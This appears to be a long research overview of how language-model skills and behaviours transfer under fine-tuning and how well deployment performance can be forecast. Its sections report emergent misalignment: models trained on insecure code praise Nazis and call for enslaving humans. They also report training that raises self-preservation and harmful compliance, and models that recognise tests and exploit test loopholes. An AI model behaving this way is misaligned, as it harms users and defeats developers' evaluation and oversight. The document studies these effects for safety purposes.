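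The best evidence for general abilities is that predictors based on demand ratings lost less accuracy on new benchmarks than predictors based on the text of the questions. The text-based predictors had more opportunity to exploit similarities in subject or wording, so those similarities can't fully explain why the ratings worked better. GPT-4o, which produced the ratings, was the most predictable of the 15 models even for the two methods that didn't use them, so its predictability doesn't show that the ratings merely reflect what GPT-4o itself finds difficult.

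The other predictors' failures are limited evidence against general abilities, because Gill, Xu and their colleagues look for similar text or similar runs and don't rate what a task demands. Their results show that learned similarity can fail to predict success in a new domain, but not whether a demand profile would have done better.

The held-out benchmarks of Zhou and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because the new questions have unfamiliar subjects or formats and also make combinations of demands that the fitting data didn't cover. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the missing demands. But unfamiliar content could cause the same drop, and in that case collecting questions with a wider range of ratings would not fix it.

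An experiment could separate the two by varying them independently. Researchers would fix the rating scales and the predictor, then write new questions of two kinds:

- Questions with unfamiliar content and familiar demands. They might concern the rules of an invented game, but have the same ratings as questions in the fitting data, including the rating for how unusual they are.
- Questions with familiar content and unfamiliar demands. These might be ordinary school algebra problems that can only be solved by also keeping track of what several people believe.

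If general abilities explain the results, predictions should stay accurate for the invented game and get worse for the algebra problems. Collecting more varied questions should then fix the algebra predictions. If resemblance explains the results, predictions for the invented game should get worse even though its ratings match those of earlier questions. The researchers should publish a predicted range for each set before running any model, then compare their predictions with two simple baselines, the model's average score and its score on the most similar past questions.

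Researchers should also repeat the experiment with long tasks for agents. The 18 scales cover only text, and few of the questions test skills such as adapting to an opponent. OpenAI Five has no ability profile, because it could not read the questions. A language model that plays StarCraft II through text commands could have one, but the profile could wrongly predict a win if winning requires an ability that none of the scales measures. Researchers could explain the loss by adding a scale for that ability, but they would then need to test the new scale on games they had not yet seen the model play.

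## How training on one domain changes skills and behaviour in others

Demand profiles describe finished models. To find out how further training changes a language model, researchers can test it in very different subjects before and after. They have done this for skills, such as solving mathematics problems, and for behaviour, such as flattering users.

### The same training in two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models by RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B-Base is a base model, which means that its developer had pretrained it on broad data but had not yet taught it to follow instructions. Gemma-3-12B-IT had already learned to follow instructions. Cheng and colleagues tested both on mathematics and on 14 benchmarks in other areas. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

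| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
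| CoQA (questions about a text) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. A few of these changes were smaller than one percentage point, but those in planning and tool use were at least that large. A forecast based only on descriptions of mathematics and planning would have been the same for both models, so it would have predicted the wrong direction for one of them. The experiment can't show which difference between the models caused the opposite results, since they come from different developers and only one had already learned to follow instructions.

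Whether training on one task helps or harms performance on another can even depend on how many attempts the model gets. In BoxNet, the model plans how to move boxes to their targets. After the mathematics training, Gemma's success rate on a single attempt fell from 9.1 to 7.3 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 16 to 30 per cent. It solved more of the problems but became less reliable on those it could already solve.

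### Which habits carry over

Cheng and colleagues explain these results by dividing an answer into two stages. The model first chooses a strategy, such as simplifying a formula or checking every case, and then carries it out. RL makes the model more likely to choose strategies that earned rewards, including on other tasks.

For each of 240 questions, the researchers compared 16 answers Qwen gave before training with 16 it gave after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear among the earlier answers to the same question, though it may just have been too rare before training to show up in 16 answers.

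Let p(z) be the probability that the model selects strategy z before training, and p′(z) the probability afterwards. If there is only one training problem, the formula is

p′(z on the new task) ∝ p(z on the new task) × [p′(z on the training problem) ÷ p(z on the training problem)]^c.

The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent c measures the overlap between the features the model uses to represent the two problems. If c is 0, training has no effect on the new task, and if c is 1, the whole change carries over. With several training problems, each contributes its own factor in square brackets.

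Suppose a model can either reason at length or reply briefly. On the training problem, RL doubles the probability of reasoning at length, from 40 to 80 per cent, and cuts the probability of replying briefly to a third of its earlier value, from 60 to 20 per cent. On the new task, the model used each strategy half the time before training. If c is 1, the new weights are 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.17, so the model now reasons at length 86 per cent of the time. If c is 0.5, the figure is 71 per cent.

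Now suppose the new task is a planning problem that the model can solve only by reasoning at length. With full overlap, its success rate rises from 50 to 86 per cent. If the new task instead requires one short command, the rate falls from 50 to 14 per cent with the same overlap. The overlap determines how strongly a habit carries over, but whether the habit helps depends on what the new task requires.

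Cheng and colleagues found a failure of this kind in tool use. Before the mathematics training, Qwen issued one correct command when asked for five facts about axolotls. After the training, it issued the same command but then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the command, which made the answer wrong.

The same training can help one model and harm another on a new task, depending on their earlier habits. According to the formula, if RL continues for long enough, a model keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, in the same proportions to each other as before. Suppose that strategies A and B survive, but only A and C work on the new task. A model that had used A, B and C for 30, 10 and 10 per cent of its answers, and useless strategies for the rest, goes from 40 to 75 per cent success. A model that had used them for 30, 30 and 40 per cent goes from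 70 to 50 per cent.

To forecast transfer with the formula, we would need to know the overlaps, the model's current strategies on the new task, and which of those strategies work there. Cheng and colleagues instead use it to interpret their scores after the fact. The formula also relies on two large simplifications, that the features stay fixed during training and that every strategy comes from a fixed list.

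The formula does suggest why supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, might do more damage than RL. RL strengthens any strategy that leads to correct answers, whereas SFT strengthens only those in the examples. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 other benchmarks and Qwen on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen got worse on fewer because the solutions were closer to what it already tended to write. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL kept skills such as calculating and listing cases more evenly balanced, while SFT often improved a few and weakened others. Neither kind of mathematics training transferred well to tasks that did not involve reasoning.

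### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a smaller Qwen base model by RL on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems concern islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles come in 36 other types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained between the first and last steps of training:

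| Trained on | Gain in mathematics | Gain in science | Gain in logic | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics helped much less with logic. Training on puzzles improved performance in science twice as much as training on mathematics did, which few people would predict from the subjects alone.

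Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, so RL on almost anything could bring out an ability it already had. Logic and puzzles were probably rarer in that data, so the model needed direct training on them. If this is right, predicting transfer to mathematics requires knowing more about the model's pretraining than about the source task. This may not hold for other models, since Gemma gained only two points on MATH500 from training on 48,000 mathematics problems.

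The order of training also matters. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a model trained only on mathematics scored 83 per cent in mathematics, and one trained only on science scored 38 per cent in science. A model trained on mathematics and then science did at least as well, scoring 83 per cent in mathematics and 41 per cent in science. A model trained in the opposite order did worse in both subjects, scoring 78 and 25 per cent.

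As with the Atari games, adding separately measured effects does not predict their combined effect. Compared with training on logic alone, training on science first lowered the final logic score by 7.6 points, and training on mathematics first lowered it by 0.3. Adding these gives a predicted loss of about 8 points for a model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic. The actual loss was 24 points, even though logic came last and should have been the least forgotten. Training on all three subjects at once gave a logic score of 95 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for logic alone.

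In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found another asymmetry, between mathematics and ordinary conversation. They trained copies of a Qwen base model on 5,000 prompts each. A program checked the final answers in mathematics, while a reward model (a network trained on people's preferences) scored the replies in conversation.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
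|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics gave less than half the possible gain in conversation. Transfer also depended on the reward. When Yin and colleagues trained on general web questions, mostly about science and technology, replacing the answer checker with the reward model raised the conversation score from 35 to 48 per cent. With mathematics prompts, the same change raised the conversation score by only four points. A description of the source task therefore has to include how the training rewards answers.

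### From puzzles to olympiad problems

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report an unusually clear case of useful transfer between distant tasks. They took a model with seven billion parameters that had learned mathematics in its earlier training, then trained it further only on four kinds of puzzle, such as connecting islands with bridges. First they used SFT on correct solutions by a stronger reasoning model, then RL. They tested it on 100 olympiad-style mathematics problems from OlymMATH-Hard:

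| Stage of puzzle training | Correct on one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5 | 16 |
| After SFT | 2.7 | 23 |
| After SFT and ordinary RL | 2.8 | 29 |
| After SFT and RL with a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36 |

The share of problems the model could solve given several attempts more than doubled without any further mathematics training, but its accuracy on a single attempt improved little. On AIME 2025, an easier mathematics competition, single-attempt accuracy rose from 9 to 27 per cent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. Part of the benefit may therefore come from imitating the stronger model's way of reasoning, and examples from another subject might have worked too.

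Maniparambil and colleagues also traced which habits carried over by dividing each solution into steps such as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. Before the puzzle training, the model hardly ever checked its work on the olympiad problems. After SFT, it checked its work about four times per solution and began to propose hypotheses and abandon failed approaches.

Ordinary RL then produced longer chains of calculating and checking, but reduced hypotheses by 70 per cent and backtracking by 80 per cent. The reduction makes sense for puzzles the model has learned to solve directly, but it can be a handicap on a hard problem when the first idea fails. The novelty bonus, which gave extra reward to correct solutions the model would previously have been unlikely to write, restored much of the lost behaviour.

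This mechanism explains only part of the improvement. On the 16 olympiad problems that the model solved only after RL with the bonus, characteristic patterns of backtracking and retrying were much more common in successful attempts (3 of 24) than in failures (8 of 488), but most successes did not contain them.

Puzzles and mathematics both involve searching and checking, so a researcher could have guessed that transfer would be positive. The amount would have been harder to guess, because the two kinds of RL used the same puzzles and starting model, yet one added 6 percentage points and the other 13. Maniparambil and colleagues tested only one starting model, and the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that the amount would differ in other models.

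### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in surprising ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, saying that AIs should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving dangerous advice.

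After the training, GPT-4o gave such answers to a set of selected questions 20 per cent of the time, having never done so before. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect.
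- Fine-tuning on the same insecure code had no such effect if the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.
- Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests made it more compliant, but did not produce the same broad misbehaviour.
- Fine-tuning on number sequences written by a model under instructions to be evil did produce it, mainly when the test questions had a similar format to the training data.

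The second experiment used the same code as the original, so the distance between the two datasets would be zero if calculated from the assistant's answers alone. Yet the effect on behaviour was completely different, and Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intention matters.

Evans (2025) suggests an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about this research. A helpful assistant would rarely write insecure code without warning the user, but a malicious one might do it often. Each training step can therefore make the examples more likely by making the assistant slightly more malicious. The model would only need to be malicious when writing code, but the training data contains no examples of good behaviour elsewhere that would limit the change to code.

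Similarity to the training data still has some influence. The misbehaviour became more frequent when Betley and colleagues asked for answers in a code format, which was closer to the training examples. Like the overlap in Cheng and colleagues' formula, similarity affects how strongly a habit appears in a new setting. But nobody could have used it to predict that the habit was malice rather than carelessness about security.

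Before releasing their paper, the researchers surveyed other researchers to check whether they would have expected the result. According to their account, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), they gave respondents a long list of possible experiments and results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. Hiding the real results among plausible alternatives was a good precaution, because people tend to find a result obvious once they know it is true. But the survey did not ask respondents to forecast the probability of each result.

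*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) later reproduced the misbehaviour but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the same model. A forecaster who knew only that the examples contained insecure code would not have predicted these results.

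A useful forecast of misalignment has to cover each kind of behaviour separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

### Predicting changes in 24 propensities

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. A propensity is a tendency in how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do. They chose 24, including flattery, power-seeking, self-preservation, cooperation, risk-taking and concern for animals. For each, they wrote at least 100 test questions, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

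They then tried to strengthen each propensity in four ways:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction given to the model before the conversation.
2. Eight examples of the behaviour, placed before the question.
3. SFT on 50 examples.
4. RL, with the score for the propensity as the reward.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a much larger model from another family. Not every method suits every model, which left 240 combinations of propensity, method and model. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 in which the method failed to strengthen the intended propensity.

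Spillover from propensity A to propensity B is the change in B after strengthening A. Hunter and colleagues measured it in standard deviations, after stretching both ends of the 0–100 scale so that changes there counted for more. Across all four methods, the typical unintended change was about a quarter as large as the intended one.

Some harmless-sounding training had worrying effects in all three models. SFT that made models claim to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations on average. SFT on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62.

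Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the spillover from SFT. They judged each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured spillovers. A correlation of 1 means the predictions put every effect in the right order, and 0 means the predictions and measurements are unrelated. The third column converts this correlation into the chance of ordering two randomly chosen effects correctly, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. The conversion assumes that predictions and measurements follow a joint bell-shaped distribution.

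| Predictor | Rank correlation | Chance of ordering two effects correctly | What someone has to run first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other models | 0.71 | 76% | SFT on A in other models |
| A system prompt for A | 0.58 | 70% | Tests of the same model, without training |
| Average spillover from other SFT | 0.58 | 70% | SFT on other propensities in the same model |
| RL on A | 0.42 | 64% | RL in the same model |
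| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 62% | Nothing |
| SFT on neutral examples | 0.34 | 62% | A few SFT runs in the same model |
| Human psychology | 0.32 | 61% | Nothing |
| The models' own predictions | 0.24 | 58% | Nothing |
| Symmetry | 0.18 | 56% | SFT on B in the same model |

A correlation of 0.71 is high enough that a developer could usefully fine-tune a small model on the 50 examples, see which propensities change most, and check those first in a large model. This would not justify skipping the other tests, because about a quarter of the predictions of which of two effects is larger would still be wrong.

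System prompts are less accurate but need even less compute, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer could use them to compare dozens of possible training goals and drop those with the worst side effects. Placing examples before the question was a much less dependable substitute for SFT. Its correlation with SFT spillover was 0.67 in the base version of Qwen but only 0.16 in the instruction-tuned version.

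Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, require no experiments on the model in question. Hunter and colleagues let it read the test questions and definitions, and in each of several conditions gave it a different theory of how training generalises. Its forecasts had correlations of 0.21 to 0.35 with the actual results, and telling it to use any method or just its intuition worked about as well as giving it the best theory. Forecasts this weak can help researchers decide which side effects to look at first when there is time for only a few tests, but those would often be the wrong ones.

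The prediction from human psychology assumes that traits which go together in people also do so in models. Narcissistic people tend to seek power, for example, so training a model to be narcissistic should make it seek power too. The correlation rose to 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest evidence from people. But training for cooperation had nearly the opposite of the expected effects, making models less agreeable and less caring towards users. This predictor can supply hypotheses to test, but a developer who relied on it would have considered cooperation training safe.

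If transfer between traits were symmetric, a developer could train a test model to be power-seeking, see which harmless traits rose or fell, and then know which harmless training might encourage power-seeking. For SFT, the correlation between the two directions was 0.18, which is too low for this. The method works better for RL, where the correlation was 0.56, close to the 0.63 from running the same RL on other models.

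The average spillover from other SFT predicts the effect of training on A by averaging the effects of training on everything else, so it ignores what A is. It predicted as well as system prompts did, and much better than Claude, human psychology or the models' own predictions. Much of the spillover evidently depends on which propensities are easy to move in a given model. Similarly, mathematics improved in the experiments of Yang and colleagues whatever the model was trained on.

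In Qwen3.5-9B, these average changes mostly moved the model back towards its base version, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 propensities. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes post-training, the later training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. A theory of spillover should therefore predict changes better than this average does, much as a transferability score has to beat a fixed list of networks.

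The study ran each combination only once, so random variation probably lowers all the correlations. The 0.71 correlation may be higher partly because two of the three models are versions of the same one. All three also learned from the same examples, which can display several traits at once. An example of cooperation might also show a willingness to do whatever the user asks, and every model could learn that too. This gives developers a reason to use the real training data in the trial rather than a similar dataset.

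### When a trial run is a good guide

In these experiments, a small trial run on a similar system predicted side effects better than any theory that Hunter and colleagues tried. Small runs were also the most reliable way to find the constants in scaling laws. A theory can account only for influences that someone has identified, but a trial run can also reflect unidentified ones, such as the length of the answers or a habit hidden in the examples.

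Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they predicted the effect of running the same training for longer. They fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps and used them to predict its scores up to step 350, by which point training had used nearly twice as much computation. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. To fit the curves, they had to test the model on each target task during training.

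It is still unclear how similar the trial system must be. The published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.24 between Qwen's and Gemma's changes on the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. With so few benchmarks, this could easily be chance, but a trial on Qwen would clearly not have helped predict Gemma's changes. Results agreed much better across Hunter and colleagues' models, even though these included a base model and came from two families. Their study measured propensities after light SFT, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured skills after long RL, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

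A trial on a weaker model can also miss an effect. Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was almost absent in weaker models trained on insecure code. Discussing the first release of the work in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues put the rate at about 5 per cent for a Qwen coding model, a quarter of the rate for GPT-4o. A developer who had trained only Qwen on the insecure code might have dismissed the misbehaviour as minor, and would not have expected GPT-4.1 to misbehave in half of its answers.

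Running the same trial on several models of different sizes would give some warning of this. If the models show the same side effects, the developer has more reason to expect them in the next model. If an effect grows with size, the developer knows to test for it again. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even for a harmless purpose.

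## What this means for confidence in deployed models

A developer who releases a model usually relies on an argument like this:

1. The model did well on our tests.
2. It will do about as well on the tasks people use it for.
3. So it will do well in use.

Testing can establish that a model does well on the tasks it was tested on. The claim that it will do well on tasks nobody has tried yet is a forecast. Ordinary statistics justify that forecast if the developer can draw the test tasks at random from the tasks people will bring. A bank that wants a model to sort its own letters can do this with last month's post, as long as next month's is similar. The developer of a general assistant can't, because many users don't yet know what they will ask for.

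We often use people's test results to predict how they will perform in practice. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of the bar exam. Someone who passes it will probably be a competent lawyer, because the understanding that the exam requires carries over to the job. We can't assume that an AI system that passes the exam would also be competent at the job.

How hard people find a test is also a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares the marks of people and models on 18 state exams in Vietnam. Rank correlations with the human marks were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.35 for three open models, none of them statistically significant, and the correlations were no better for five closed models. Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on the exam people found hardest, a mathematics exam with an average human mark of 4.78 out of 10.

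### Ability, behaviour and visible failure

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads a business's invoices and pays them. A customer who hears that the agent works will expect that it can read invoices, that it will pay only what the customer wants paid, and that its mistakes will be easy to notice. The developer needs separate evidence for each of these.

The best evidence is for predicting a model's ability. Predictors based on demand ratings did much better than guessing, even on whole benchmarks they had not seen, though few of the questions were very hard.

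To predict how a model will behave, developers mostly have to rely on trial runs with similar models. These give only a rough idea of the side effects of training, and emergent misalignment surprised researchers in the field. A very capable model may also behave poorly. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with.

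We have the least evidence about whether failures will be visible. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes tests of older models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Models that had learned to follow instructions were right more often, and their answers varied less with the wording of a question. They also declined to answer less often and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people missed, particularly on difficult questions. Current models may be better or worse at this. Accuracy scores can't settle the question because they count all mistakes equally, whether or not people notice them.

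Suppose the agent gets 50 of every 1,000 invoices wrong, both in tests and at a new customer. In the tests, 40 of the mistakes were obvious, such as a payment of zero, and staff caught them. At the new customer, only 10 are obvious. Accuracy is still 95 per cent, but the number of uncaught mistakes has risen from 10 to 40.

### An interval that doesn't need a distance

The developer wants to give the next customer a performance figure with a margin of error. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, show how to calculate one without measuring how different the customers are. They treat each setting, or domain, as a random draw from a single population. The domains can differ in any way, as long as nothing sets the new one apart in advance.

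Suppose the company has finished its agent and tested it at 19 businesses, where it got between 1 and 8 per cent of invoices wrong. A twentieth business now signs up. If all 20 are draws from the same population, each is equally likely to have the highest error rate. The chance that the new business's error rate will exceed 8 per cent is therefore at most 1 in 20, so the company can forecast a rate of 8 per cent or less with at least 95 per cent confidence.

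In general, the chance that the new error stays within the chosen limit is at least

τ × (n − r) ÷ (n + 1),

where n is the number of domains with data, r is the number of them used to train the model, and τ is the share of past errors that fall within the limit. If the limit is the worst past error, τ is effectively 1. The agent was already finished before the tests, so r is 0 and the result is 19/20.

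If the developer instead trains a new agent on data from one business each time and tests it on another, r is 1 and the confidence falls to 18/20, or 90 per cent. With 19 businesses, there are 19 × 18 = 342 ways to choose a training business and a different test business. Adding the new business makes 20 × 19 = 380. The developer has measured 342 of these 380 equally likely combinations, or 90 per cent.

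The confidence level depends on the number of businesses. Another million invoices from the same 19 would give more precise error rates for those businesses, but the guarantee would still be 95 per cent. For 99 per cent, the developer would need 99 businesses. The guarantee also applies to only one new business at a time. If another hundred sign up, as many as five of them, on average, could have more errors than the worst of the 19, and the method doesn't limit how many more errors they could have.

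Andrews and colleagues tried the method on predictions of the guaranteed sum that someone would consider as good as a gamble, such as an even chance of winning $100. The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 published papers. Flexible machine-learning methods usually predicted slightly better than economic models with a few parameters within a single group, but the economic models were more dependable across groups.

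In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews and colleagues express each error as a multiple of the lowest error achievable on the new group. The interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for an economic model called cumulative prospect theory, and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest. They guaranteed 81 per cent confidence for these intervals, which the formula in the later version raises to 86 per cent. Someone who chose between the methods by testing them within one group would usually have picked the one with the greater risk of a very large error on another group. Tuning the machine-learning methods by their results within the training group also made them transfer worse than leaving them at their default settings.

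The intervals became almost identical when Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had seen the same gambles. The machine-learning methods therefore seem to have had trouble with new gambles rather than new people. The economic models contain a rule that relates one gamble to another, which helps when the inputs change.

### When the next customer isn't a random draw

To use this method, someone has to decide what counts as one domain. Thirty of the 44 groups came from a single study of different countries. With one domain used for training, counting each group as a domain gives 96 per cent confidence that the next error will be no worse than the worst so far. Counting each paper as a domain leaves only 14 domains and lowers the figure to 87 per cent. Similarly, a developer who tests an agent at 19 branches of one supermarket chain has learned about other branches of that chain, but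 has sampled only one business.

The tested domains may also be unrepresentative. Andrews and colleagues mention energy-saving experiments in which the programme tended to have different effects in the places that took part than elsewhere. Similarly, businesses that volunteer to try a new agent may have unusually tidy records. The method also assumes there are no predictable trends over time, and the earlier version of the paper says that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to be draws from one population.

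If the developer can limit how unrepresentative the tests are, part of the guarantee survives. Let Γ be the largest factor by which any kind of business is more common, or less common, among new customers than among tested ones. The confidence is then at least τ × (n − r) ÷ (n + Γ²). For 19 tests of a finished agent, this gives:

| Γ | Confidence that the new error is no worse than the worst of 19 |
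|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 95% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 16% |

If the new customer is a hospital and the tests could not have included one, no value of Γ is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. It also fails if a fraudster designs invoices to fool the agent, because the fraudster looks for the worst case instead of drawing a case at random.

The same problem arises in predicting transfer from Dota 2 to StarCraft II. A researcher could draw 20 games at random from a catalogue, measure transfer from Dota 2 to 19 of them, and use the results to state an interval for the twentieth. But that interval would apply to a game drawn at random, and someone who asks about StarCraft II has usually chosen it because it is complex, famous or similar to Dota 2 in some way.

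A developer with a long record of releases could apply the method to those releases. Andrews and colleagues say in the earlier version that it can handle policy changes if there are many before-and-after pairs, all drawn from one population. Here each pair would be a model's score in testing and its score in use. After 19 releases, the developer could say how much worse the next model might do in use than in testing. However, each new model is more capable than the last and people use it differently, and the method works only if there is no such trend.

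### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a growing consensus among governments and experts on the need to close this gap promptly.

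In their February report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the capabilities of leading AI systems "jagged". These systems could answer expert questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors during long tasks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, the experts also found that performance falls in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. A developer who tests mostly in English therefore has reason to expect worse results for some users.

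Bengio and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. This is worse than having too few tests, because if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, another thousand recognisable tests will give results with the same bias. The interval would then be based only on cases the model recognises as tests, which real use does not include.

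### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Developers have begun to measure whether a model that can do a simple task does it every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how often it makes mistakes. In November 2026 they released a test of 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows several coffee mugs, and the model must count those in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

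The questions come in families of four close variants. Under the strictest rule, a model passes a family only if it is right consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, and each got at least one answer right in every family. Under the strictest rule, they passed 80.5 to 92.4 per cent of families, with an average of 85.8. For the weakest model, the difference between what it could do sometimes and what it did consistently was 80 percentage points.

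Part of this drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. The lower scores of the best models are therefore not strong evidence that small changes of wording confuse them. But this compounding of errors matters a great deal for agents. If the invoice agent must take 20 steps and gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time.

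Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Given this pattern, a developer can, for example, ask a person to check invoices that arrive as photographs.

The results don't give a general failure rate for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues did not choose the questions at random. They began with questions on which at least one of five earlier models had made a mistake in four attempts, and kept those where a failure would look absurd. This is a good way to find weak spots, but it probably makes models look less reliable than they are on a typical easy question. It also makes the test go out of date quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the previous six months, and invites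 the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong.

### Working without a forecast

Engineers in other fields often restrict the situations in which a system operates, so they don't need to predict its performance in every possible one. An aircraft's manual sets limits on speed, weight and altitude, and test pilots have flown the aircraft within those limits. Developers of self-driving cars specify an operating domain, such as certain mapped streets in good weather, and the car is supposed to stop or hand over control outside it. OpenAI Five similarly played a restricted version of Dota 2.

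In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), the safety researcher contrasted AI with engineering disciplines that concentrate on reliability. Gleave said that agents such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five badly lacked robustness and failed in surprising ways, but that self-driving cars, a field where the risks are obvious, had a reasonably good safety record. Gleave added that new aircraft have had accidents too, despite very high standards.

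An operating domain can replace a forecast only if somebody can tell when the system has left it, and if its boundary separates what the model can handle from what it can't. Altitude and rainfall are easy to measure, but "questions about British tax law" is a much vaguer boundary that a user can cross halfway through a sentence. People also have to draw the boundary using their own judgement of what is similar, which can be wrong. The materials study found that compounds of an unseen element were often well within the range the models had learned, and the Vietnamese exam results suggest that people are equally bad at guessing what will be hard. A strict boundary also removes much of the value of a general model.

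Staged release gives the developer evidence from real use before the model reaches everyone. If the early users are enthusiasts who understand the model's weaknesses, the developer learns little from them about later users. The developer can fix this by choosing the early users at random. If 200 businesses are waiting for the invoice agent, the company could install it first at 19 of them drawn at random. The other 181 then come from the same population, so the 95 per cent interval holds for a business picked at random from those 181.

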